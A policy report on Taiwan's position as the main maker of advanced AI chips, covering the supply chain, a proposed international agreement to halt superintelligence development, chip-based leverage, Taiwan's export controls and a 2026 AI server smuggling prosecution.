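# Taiwan's leverage and vulnerability as the main maker of advanced AI chips

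## How advanced AI chips are made and what a halt agreement would ask of their makers

Factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the most advanced processors used to train and run large AI models. Some researchers and public figures want governments to halt AI development before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. To enforce a halt, governments would have to know where those processors are and decide who may buy new ones. Much of that work would fall on Taiwan or on companies based there.

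### From a design to a server

NVIDIA, the American company that leads the market for AI processors, owns no chip factories. It designs processors, writes software for them and pays other companies to make them, an arrangement the industry calls "fabless". NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* names the company's main suppliers. Its newest platform, Vera Rubin, is an example of how NVIDIA and these suppliers divide the work.

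NVIDIA sends a set of files describing every layer of the circuit to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Its machines project the circuit pattern with ultraviolet light onto a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across, then etch the pattern and add material, repeating this layer by layer for months. A finished wafer holds a few dozen large processors and is cut into pieces called dies. The market research firm TrendForce, relaying press reports, dates volume production of the Rubin chips on TSMC's 3-nanometre process from early 2026. The previous generation, Blackwell, uses a 4-nanometre process. NVIDIA also has Samsung, in South Korea, make the Groq 3, a specialised chip for running language models, according to TrendForce's *Key GTC Takeaways*.

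A processor this fast spends much of its time idle unless data reaches it quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor. NVIDIA buys its memory from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron. TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that customers also use TSMC's 3-nanometre process for HBM base dies, the logic layer at the bottom of a memory stack.

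Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies and memory stacks into one unit. TSMC's version, CoWoS (short for "chip on wafer on substrate"), sets them side by side on a thin layer with far denser wiring than an ordinary circuit board allows. An AI chip can't work until this step is done, so a shortage of packaging delays deliveries just as a shortage of wafers does. Intel and other companies also offer advanced packaging, and Wei conceded in April 2026 that the competing technology was attractive.

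The last step is assembly. Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and other Taiwanese manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into racks, each holding 72 Rubin processors. By NVIDIA's count, more than a million rack components for Vera Rubin come together in Taiwan from 25 factory sites, but the wider supply chain is less concentrated. In its announcement of full production, NVIDIA (2026) counted more than 350 factories in 30 countries in that chain, with 150 partners in Taiwan. Other countries can also assemble racks, but far fewer places can make the processors.

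TSMC sells to NVIDIA, and NVIDIA sells to the companies that build servers and run data centres. So although TSMC has the scarcest skill in the supply chain, it does not normally choose the country where its chips end up. A rule about where chips may go would have to bind the designer and the server maker as well.

### Process generations and the time a factory takes

A process generation, or "node", is a complete method for making transistors of a certain size and density, including the machines, the materials and the order of the steps. Names such as 5, 3 and 2 nanometres once referred to a measurable feature of the chip. They are now labels, and a smaller number means a newer method. In 2026, "leading-edge" means roughly 3 nanometres and below. In this report, an advanced AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models, usually made at 5 nanometres or below and packaged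 with high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

TSMC's next generation, A14, is a fair example of how much chips improve from one generation to the next. Compared with the 2-nanometre process, it will run 10 to 15% faster at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, and fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area, Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A buyer can manage one generation behind, but the gains compound. If every generation saved as much power as A14, a buyer three generations behind would need between 2.4 and 2.9 times the electricity for the same work.

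Catching up is slow. Wei estimated that it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach full output. Even with a finished process, TSMC, the most experienced company in the business, needs three to five years. It takes two to three years to build a factory and one to two more to "ramp" it, which means raising output and the share of working chips to a commercial level. Construction of TSMC's second Arizona factory was complete by April 2026, but the company didn't expect volume production there until the second half of 2027.

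New processes also take time to matter commercially. TSMC began high-volume production at 2 nanometres in the last quarter of 2025. Two quarters later the process brought in 3% of the company's wafer revenue, and by the third quarter of 2026 it had reached 8%, as 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報*, reported for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The 3-nanometre process, in production since late 2022, accounted for 33%, and 5 nanometres for 28%. (These figures include phone chips and much else besides AI.)

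Money is also a barrier, though probably a smaller one than experience. TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, compared with $101 billion for the previous three years combined. It puts its newest process in Taiwan first because the factory has to work closely with the research staff there. Unlike a newcomer, TSMC can also add some leading-edge output without waiting for a new building, and it is doing so by converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work.

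### Taiwan's government and TSMC

Taiwan governs itself, with its own elected president, armed forces and currency. Its official name is the Republic of China, after the state whose government lost the Chinese civil war and retreated to the island in 1949. The People's Republic of China claims Taiwan as part of its territory and has never renounced the use of force to take it. Only about a dozen states recognise Taiwan. The United States does not, although it sells Taiwan most of the weapons Taiwan imports. Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations and cannot join most treaties as a state. The World Trade Organization, however, admits any territory that runs its own foreign trade, and Taiwan has been a member since 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu".

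In arguments about chips, "Taiwan" often means either the government in Taipei or TSMC. The government makes law, issues export permits and conducts relations with other governments. TSMC is a company with shares listed in Taipei and New York. The state put up almost half of its starting capital in 1987 and remains the largest single shareholder, but foreign investors now own most of it. The government and the company cooperate closely. In 2021, for example, the government let TSMC and Foxconn negotiate for COVID-19 vaccines on its behalf, and they bought BioNTech's through a Chinese sales agent. But their interests can diverge. To use chips for diplomatic ends, the government would have to order TSMC to favor some customers over others, and TSMC's Wei told investors in April 2026 that, with capacity tight, "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers".

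### What a halt agreement is, and why it relies on chips

A halt agreement is a proposed international agreement to stop AI development toward superintelligence while allowing narrower and safer uses. None is in force, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, has published a detailed draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap how much computation anyone may use to train a model and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. Existing models would stay in use, and applications such as self-driving cars could continue. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political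 will for it does not yet exist.

The cap is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The draft would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. This ceiling is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the 10<sup>24</sup> limit.

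Neither Washington nor Beijing would take the other's word that it was keeping to the cap, so the draft needs something inspectors can check. Chips are physical, so inspectors can count them, whereas people can easily copy software and ideas and carry them anywhere. Chips are also expensive and come from few factories. Scher and colleagues price 16 of NVIDIA's H100 processors at about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31,000 each, and frontier development takes thousands. An earlier study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), argued for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, but the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to watch.

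I think of this as two separate tasks.

Inspectors would have to find existing chips and track every new one from the factory onward. Taiwan could help a great deal with tracking new chips but little with finding existing ones. Scher and colleagues insist on both because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they become a small share of the world's total. Even if an embargo stopped all new sales, a country could still use the chips it had already bought.

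Better algorithms are the other weak point. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> in three years, so a far smaller cluster of chips could produce it. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. If the research restrictions failed, control over chips would become less effective each year, and any influence Taiwan had through its chips would shrink too.

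The makers' most immediate duty would be record-keeping. Scher and Thiergart suggest first establishing where chips are, for instance by monitoring fabrication plants, and then watching them with inspections and cameras. TSMC would presumably have to account for wafers and packaged units, and the server makers for the racks they ship. Designers such as NVIDIA might also have to build in a way for chips to report their location. In one method, the chip exchanges signals with servers around the world, and the response times show roughly where it is. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. Physical inspection could start at once, but most of the technical methods need years of development.

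### Halt-conditioned supply

The makers would also have to turn some buyers away. Scher and colleagues want export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, aimed mainly at states outside the agreement (non-parties). This report uses "halt-conditioned supply" to mean selling advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them only to states that have joined a halt agreement (parties) and accept its checks. The policy rewards joining as well as penalizing staying out, since the draft also offers parties access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

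The draft agreement's chip controls would differ from the export controls already in force. The United States now requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and NVIDIA reported that by the end of its 2026 fiscal year it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market. Under the draft agreement, China would be a founding member and could buy chips subject to inspection, while the controls would apply to countries that had not joined. If China stayed out, it would be the most important country for the controls to stop, and Taiwan, the main supplier, is within range of its missiles.

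It is unclear whether Taiwan would enforce a policy of supplying chips only on condition of a halt, which would mean giving up sales for an agreement it might not be allowed to sign. It is also unclear whether such a policy would give China more or less reason to attack or coerce Taiwan.

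## What leverage means and how much Taiwan's chip production gives it

Leverage is the ability to change another actor's conduct by credibly threatening to withhold something it needs and cannot soon replace. For Taiwan to have leverage over a foreign government through chips, five conditions have to hold at once:

1. The government needs the chips badly enough to change its conduct to get them.
2. It cannot soon replace them, either by buying elsewhere or by making its own.
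3. Taiwan has the power to withhold them, which includes stopping resale through other countries.
4. Taiwan can bear the cost, both in lost sales and in whatever the other side does in return.
5. The government believes that Taiwan would go through with it.

The answer therefore depends on whom Taiwan is threatening, as the fourth condition shows. Semiconductors make up about a fifth of Taiwan's economy, according to the German broadcaster DW, and refusing to serve American customers would be ruinous. Refusing a country that buys few chips would cost very little in 2026, because another customer would take the wafers. TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre lines were fully booked in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

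### Market share and vetoes

Market share measures who sells a good today, while the second condition is about who could sell it in time. A company with 90% of a market has little leverage if its rivals could double their output within months, and one with 10% can have a good deal if everybody else has sold out. TSMC's position is strong mainly because, by C.C. Wei's estimate, a competitor would need five to seven years to bring a new process to full output.

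TSMC has a veto over NVIDIA's Rubin processors, meaning it can stop their production altogether. But using the veto would leave all of NVIDIA's customers without these chips, including the American ones. Putting pressure on one state requires refusing to supply that state while still supplying the others, which TSMC can't do without the chip designers' help.

The restrictions on Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, are an example of selective refusal. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that American export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC and that Huawei developed its Ascend AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain. TSMC withheld the chips, but the US government made the decision and held any leverage that came with it.

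Taiwan's veto is also one of several. An AI processor needs logic dies, memory and packaging in fixed proportions, and more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. If the year's supply of each is enough for *L*, *M* and *P* processors respectively, then

output = min(*L*, *M*, *P*).

Suppose the industry has enough logic dies for 12 million processors, packaging for 10 million and memory for 8 million. It can make only 8 million processors. TSMC could cut its wafer output by a third without changing that number, but a single missed memory shipment would reduce it. But if the supply of any of the three stopped completely, output would fall to zero.

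Epoch AI judged that memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chips in late 2025. A Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years. Only Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung make high-bandwidth memory in quantity. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project the finest circuit patterns and are needed to make chips with a process of 5 nanometres or below. American companies design most AI processors, and chipmakers everywhere depend on American design software and equipment.

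Taiwan is exposed because its chip production depends on other countries. If South Korea stopped shipping memory, TSMC's packaging lines would run short once they had used up their stocks. The effect would be slower if the Netherlands stopped supplying EUV machines, parts and servicing. TSMC could not add new machines, but those already in Taiwan would keep running until they needed parts or servicing. The United States also has legal power over TSMC. Taiwan probably could not maintain a chip policy for long if all three countries opposed it.

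Any one of these governments could probably use its veto to stop the production of new AI chips, so a halt agreement that let production continue under inspection would need the cooperation of all of them, including Taiwan.

### What the "90 percent" figures count

People mean different things when they say Taiwan makes 90% of the world's most advanced chips. One version goes back to 2021, when the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), an American trade body, reported that Taiwan had 92% of the world's factory capacity below 10 nanometres and South Korea had the other 8%. That figure covered chips of every kind, including phone chips. A more recent version, which DW uses, is that TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI. This figure is for one company, which now has factories outside Taiwan.

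The claim is well supported for AI chips. Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and TSMC makes nearly all the chips that NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD design. The 2021 figure is out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* cites later SIA numbers for the same cut-off, which show that South Korea's share had risen to 31% by 2022.

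Taiwan's measured lead in advanced chips depends heavily on which manufacturing processes count as advanced. SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) defines "leading-edge" as 5 nanometres or smaller and "advanced" as below 10, and gives the United States 0% of advanced logic capacity in 2022. Intel had large, modern American factories at the time, but its best process still counted as 10 nanometres, just outside the definition. The OECD sets the line at 20 nanometres. By that measure, the United States had more than half as much capacity as Taiwan in September 2025, with 0.84 million wafers a month against 1.55 million, converted to 8-inch wafers. An older TrendForce estimate, reported in van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, gives Taiwan a higher share of the processes that use EUV than of everything at 16 nanometres and below.

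A foundry's revenue share counts everything it sells, not just AI processors. TrendForce and Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* give TSMC nearly the same share because both compare it with other foundries. *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026), from the research firm IDC, gives a much lower share because IDC's definition of the market also includes packaging companies, photomask makers, and companies such as Intel that manufacture their own designs.

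| Share | Whose | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Taiwan | Factory capacity below 10 nm, published 2021 | SIA |
| 69% | Taiwan | Factory capacity below 10 nm, 2022 | Tom's Hardware |
| 80% | Taiwan | Capacity for processes that use EUV, older estimate | van Gerven |
| 68% | Taiwan | Capacity at 16/14 nm and below, older estimate | van Gerven |
| Over 90% | TSMC | Most advanced chips used in AI | DW |
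| 72.5% | TSMC | Foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 | TrendForce |
| 73% | TSMC | Foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| 44% | TSMC | Revenue in IDC's wider market, 2026 forecast | Zeng |

The figure for AI chips is the relevant one for leverage over AI, and packaging adds to that leverage. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find no alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging at comparable scale or yield (the share of units that work). Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month and still cannot meet demand. Some of the overflow goes to ASE, which handles testing and the later packaging steps, but ASE is also Taiwanese, so customers that use it are just as dependent on the island.

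### Samsung, Intel and SMIC as substitutes

Intel and Samsung both had a 2-nanometre chip on the market before TSMC, in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), which did not expect a device with a TSMC 2-nanometre chip until the third quarter. But both rivals lack volume and outside customers, and Samsung also has low yields.

Samsung comes closest to being a substitute for TSMC. It makes its own HBM, produces NVIDIA's Groq 3 and has a $16.5 billion long-term agreement with Tesla. Zeng described Samsung's 2-nanometre yields in March 2026 as gradually improving, and in the second quarter Counterpoint Research still called better yield the company's major target. TrendForce put Samsung's foundry revenue that quarter at $3.26 billion and TSMC's at nearly $40.2 billion, about twelve times as much. Even if Samsung's foundries made nothing but AI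 processors, they could replace only a small part of what TSMC makes.

Intel is mass-producing chips on its newest process, 18A, but for its own products, the laptop processor Panther Lake and the data-centre processor Clearwater Forest. Zeng reports that leading American chip designers had begun evaluating a variant of 18A by March 2026. Evaluation is an early step, because a designer has to rework a chip for a different foundry's process and test it before placing a large order.

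If South Korea and the United States joined a halt agreement, Samsung and Intel would offer little way around it, since the same rules would presumably bind them. If either country stayed out, even a modest supply from Samsung or Intel would matter, because a state outside the agreement needs far fewer chips than the whole world buys.

China's domestic substitute is SMIC, the country's largest foundry. Its revenue rose 20% from the previous quarter to more than $3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, close behind Samsung's. TrendForce attributes the growth to parts for PCs and notebooks, and to supporting chips for AI servers. China's capacity is still mostly for older chips. The OECD counts 4.23 million wafers a month at 20 nanometres and above and 0.39 million below 20 nanometres, a quarter of Taiwan's capacity in that range. SMIC also has little spare capacity, having run at 93.7% in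 the first quarter, according to Counterpoint Research. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, and HBM is hard for Chinese companies to make.

SMIC is therefore nowhere near able to replace TSMC worldwide, but China only needs it to supply China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has already overtaken NVIDIA as the country's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Huawei took the lead because NVIDIA's official exports paused, and rated speed may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. Still, the second condition of leverage is weaker for China than for anyone else.

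Leverage from chip production will probably weaken for everyone over the decades that a halt might last. Tom's Hardware reports an SIA forecast that Taiwan will have 47% of capacity below 10 nanometres in 2032 and the United States 28%, though some of the American capacity will be TSMC's.

### The chips already sold

An embargo leaves existing chips running, so its effect depends partly on how many there are. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attribute 1.12 million of them, or 5.5%, to China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

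The Chinese figure understates how much computing power China can use. It covers chips sold to companies based in China but leaves out smuggled ones, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, and Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the rated computing power of one NVIDIA H100. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China and would raise the known total by about half.

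Suppose a cut-off froze China's stock of chips completely, with Huawei's production stopped as well. If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor *a* each year, then after *t* years the frozen stock can do what would have taken *a<sup>t</sup>* times as many chips at the start. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, which makes the stock equivalent to nine times as many chips after two years.

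That rate is an older estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Across those models, the computation needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still includes that estimate among the four it pools. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives a newer best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike most earlier estimates, Ho's includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Over two years, Ho's best guess compounds to a 100-fold reduction, with a range from 4-fold to 2,500-fold.

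Other recent estimates vary just as widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates progress at 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed, or 2.6-fold over two years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute that published the draft agreement, measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. At its headline rate, the frozen stock would be worth 3,600 times as many chips after two years. The example's figure of nine is fairly cautious, but too uncertain to rely on.

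A serious objection to the whole calculation is that many improvements only help in larger training runs. An earlier study had found a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of those years in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They allow less than another tenfold for innovations they did not test, which brings the total to under a hundredfold in eleven years, or about 1.5-fold a year. Much of the rest of the 22,000-fold gain appeared only as training runs grew. Ho gives an example from their experiments. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times that size.

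If this is right, AI progress would slow with a fixed stock of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version of this, in which better algorithms raise capability only until they catch up with the available computing power. Capability then stagnates until someone adds chips.

The objection is a serious one, but it probably doesn't justify denial as a policy on its own. The experiments behind it used at most 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and the conclusions about modern models extrapolate five orders of magnitude beyond that. Ho also points out that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. And a country with a million chips can scale up without buying more, by using a larger share of them for one training run or by letting the run go on for longer.

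Even without better software, a small cluster can reach the draft agreement's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 1,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would take 29 days. If software efficiency tripled each year, about 110 could do the same work in the same time after two years. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. No plausible embargo would keep 110 chips out of a determined country. It is less clear whether a model of that size would be dangerous, since frontier projects now use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

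Denying a country chips has more effect when states are racing to develop AI than when they are trying to halt its development. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, by Epoch AI's count of November 2026. If that growth continued, a country that had a small part of the total and got no new chips would see its share fall to about a seventh of the original in two years. It could run fewer copies of its models and try fewer experiments than its rivals. But a halt aims to keep every state below a fixed level of capability, and a country can cross that level even while falling further behind.

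Controlling new chips helps a halt mainly by limiting how much inspectors have to look for. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when a country joins. They expect that if the dangerous amount of computation shrinks, tracking new chips will remain feasible but finding hidden ones will get harder. Satellites can reliably detect an unconcealed data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are much worse at detecting smaller ones. On the order of a million chips may already have no traceable owner.

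The start date of the controls would therefore matter a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Starting the controls a year late would leave a much larger stock of computing capacity outside them.

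## Taiwan's own export controls and the 2025 listing of Huawei and SMIC

To refuse chips to a particular country, Taiwan's government needs the legal power to stop shipments and punish anyone who disguises their destination. The Foreign Trade Act gives it most of that power. But by early December 2026 the government had hardly used the Act to keep AI chips from China, and sending an AI server there without a permit was still not a crime in itself.

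### How the permit system works

Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019), goods can be exported freely unless the government announces a restriction. Article 13 requires a permit to export strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC). It lets the ministry decide which goods count as SHTC and which destinations are restricted. The ministry publishes these decisions in the government gazette and can change them without the legislature's approval.

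The ministry mostly copies its lists of goods from international arrangements. An official quoted in the Taipei Times (2025) mentioned the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), and similar groups for nuclear, missile and chemical technology. Taiwan belongs to none of the four main groups, according to *Taiwan Export Control Information*, a page from the US Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS). It follows their rules anyway, and in 2009 it adopted the European Union's list of dual-use goods. Since 2004 it has also had a "catch-all" rule, which can cover unlisted goods if the buyer or the intended use is suspect.

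The ministry also names restricted areas. *Strategic High-tech Commodities*, an entry in the International Energy Agency's policy database, lists them as Russia, Belarus, China, Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Sudan. The controlled goods differ by area. Separately, the ministry keeps an entity list of organisations and people, and exporters need a permit to send them controlled goods.

Exporters apply to the International Trade Administration, an agency of the Ministry of Economic Affairs. The ministry's *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) require them to declare who will use the goods and for what. They must support this with a certificate from the importing country's government or just a written assurance from the buyer. If the goods came to Taiwan from a country that requires its own approval for re-export, the exporter must also produce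 that approval.

An ordinary permit lasts six months and can cover several shipments. A company with an approved internal compliance programme can get a three-year permit covering many buyers in many countries, but it must send the trade administration an internal review every March. The official English text is clumsily worded, but it seems to exempt these companies from permits for exports to the United States or Japan if the buyer is not on the entity list.

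Customs officers hold back goods that lack a required permit, and they can detain certain goods that pass through a Taiwanese port on the way to a restricted area. Exporters must keep their records for five years and show them to officials on request.

Taiwan requires a licence for exports to Huawei and SMIC, whereas the IEA entry describes exports of semiconductors, circuits and chips to Iran, Russia and Belarus as prohibited. An export that needs a licence is unlawful until an official approves it, which may well happen, but no official can approve a prohibited export. In practice, the difference depends on how officials decide applications, since a licence requirement works as a ban if they refuse every application and only produces records if they grant every one.

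The penalties depend mainly on the destination. The table shows the maximum for each type of violation.

| Violation | Article | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting SHTC to a restricted area without a permit | 27 | Five years in prison and a fine of NT$3 million |
| Exporting SHTC anywhere else without a permit | 27-2 | Administrative fine of NT$3 million, a one-year trading suspension or loss of registration |
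| Breaking a suspension of trade with a whole country | 28 | Administrative fine of NT$3 million or a one-year trading suspension, with loss of registration in serious cases |

Only the first of these is a crime. NT$3 million is a little over $90,000, or roughly the price of three H100 processors in 2025.

### The listing of June 2025

On 10 June 2025 the trade administration added 601 names to the entity list, including Huawei, SMIC and some of their subsidiaries. The other additions included organisations in Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar and China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Taiwan Adds Huawei, SMIC, Hundreds More to Its Entity List*. The update brought the list to 10,844 names, by the count in WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025).

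The trade administration cited arms proliferation and other national security concerns. It said it had relied mainly on the sanctions and control lists of the United Nations Security Council and friendly countries. *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by the Taipei Times, reports that American officials had been telling Taipei for years that Huawei was helping the Chinese military, and that President Lai Ching-te's administration reached the same conclusion in June 2025.

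Trade with the United States was probably also a motive. About a month before the listing, Taiwan told the US Commerce Department that it would extend its semiconductor controls and was willing to work more closely with Washington. Lai also promised that year to address American concerns about export controls, but did not say what those concerns were.

A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry responded to the listing by accusing Lai's Democratic Progressive Party of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US" and said this would only hurt Taiwan. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Export Compliance Daily that the matter was one of "China's internal affairs, not a diplomatic issue" and referred questions to the Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles Beijing's policy toward the island. Neither reply announced a countermeasure. The lack of one is weak evidence of how Beijing would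 react to broader controls, because the listing cut off little that Huawei and SMIC could still get.

The United States had put Huawei on its own entity list in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. Its foreign direct product rule also extends US controls to many goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC had therefore stopped making advanced chips for Huawei before the Taiwanese listing.

The listing probably had more effect on goods that American rules did not reach, such as materials, parts and equipment from smaller Taiwanese suppliers. Nusca (2025), in *Taiwan moves to restrict China tech*, mentioned reports from two years earlier that several Taiwanese companies were helping Huawei build chip plants in China. The listing gave Taiwan its own legal basis for stopping shipments of these goods, so its customs officers could act without waiting for the United States.

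Accounts differ on which exports to listed companies need a permit. Nusca wrote that Taiwanese companies need approval to ship "anything" to a listed company. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025), which summarises the official statement, limits the requirement to controlled items. MLex's account fits the regulations better.

The reports on the listing give no figures for licences requested, granted or refused, so it is hard to say how strictly the trade administration has applied the requirement, and an outsider can't tell whether Huawei and SMIC face a ban in practice. The list has kept growing, and Global Trade Alert's *Chinese Taipei* (2026) records another 145 additions on 9 June 2026. Taiwan's list still doesn't match the American one. In August, a researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings*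 (2026) urged the government to review the names that Washington had added before 2022, but advised against adopting every American designation automatically.

### The gap for AI chips

An entity list covers only the buyers it names, and a Chinese buyer can always buy through a company that isn't on it. Controls on exports to a whole country are meant to catch those purchases. Taiwan had such controls for China, but they didn't cover AI chips.

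The economy ministry listed China as a restricted area for only 12 categories of semiconductor wafer-making equipment. The list for China did not include integrated circuits or key wafer materials, 許 (2026) reported for Taiwan's public broadcaster in *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*. Chung Chia-pin, a ruling-party legislator, compared the 12 categories with the more than ten thousand items that Taiwan controls for other restricted areas. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that international conditions had changed and that the ministry would review the 12 categories, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency (*立委籲修法加嚴晶片輸中 龔明鑫：將重新盤點清單*, 2026).

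Kung also explained the gap by saying that Taiwan follows the Wassenaar rules, as 三立新聞網's *鍾佳濱痛斥台灣晶片出口中國未管制 龔明鑫說明！* (2026) reported in June. This only partly explains it, because Wassenaar does not require members to treat China as a restricted area, yet Taiwan had already done so for equipment. Restricting equipment but not chips would make sense if the aim was to keep China from building a rival chip industry while Taiwanese companies went on selling chips to Chinese customers, but much less sense if the aim was to limit China's AI computing power.

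As a result, Article 27, which carries prison terms, did not apply to an AI chip or server going to China. At most, the exporter risked an administrative fine under Article 27-2. Officials warned sellers that they might be breaking American rules, according to the Bloomberg article, but they couldn't prosecute anyone in Taiwan for the export itself.

On a literal reading, the gap affected even the Huawei listing, because Article 27 refers to restricted areas but not to listed companies. If China was not a restricted area for chips, sending them to Huawei without a permit may also have carried only a fine.

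### The Super Micro case

In May 2026 Taiwanese authorities made their first known arrests for AI chip smuggling. The case involved servers from Super Micro, an American company that builds them around NVIDIA's processors. Prosecutors pursued it without a law against the export.

According to the indictment, a Taiwanese company called Flying Tiger Technology got approval to buy 130 servers with NVIDIA's B300 chips by saying it would install them in Taiwan. 何 (2026) reported in *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* that an NVIDIA senior manager and two Super Micro employees in Taiwan allegedly helped forge the documents. The group got 74 servers to Chinese customers through Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. Customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped the other 56. Super Micro said it was cooperating and was not under investigation.

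Prosecutors in Keelung brought the indictment on 24 August. The public broadcaster and 大纪元's *涉走私英伟达芯片至中国 台湾8人遭起诉* (2026) count eight defendants, while most other reports count nine. The main charges were breach of trust and forgery. 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026) reports that three defendants were also charged under the Securities and Exchange Act over assets allegedly taken from another company, and that the authorities were still looking for one more suspect.

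These charges treat the case as a fraud. Breach of trust requires that employees betrayed their companies, and forgery requires a falsified document, so prosecutors had to prove deception, although the harm that concerned the government was the servers reaching China. They could prove it here because NVIDIA and Super Micro had strict internal rules for the defendants to get around. A seller with no such rules and honest paperwork would have committed neither offence. The Bloomberg article similarly describes the existing laws as a harder bar to meet.

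The quantities were small by the industry's standards but would matter to a halt agreement. Servers of this type usually hold eight processors, so 74 servers would contain about 590, each more than twice as fast as an H100. Together they would have more computing power than 1,000 H100s, which could reach the draft agreement's training ceiling in a month.

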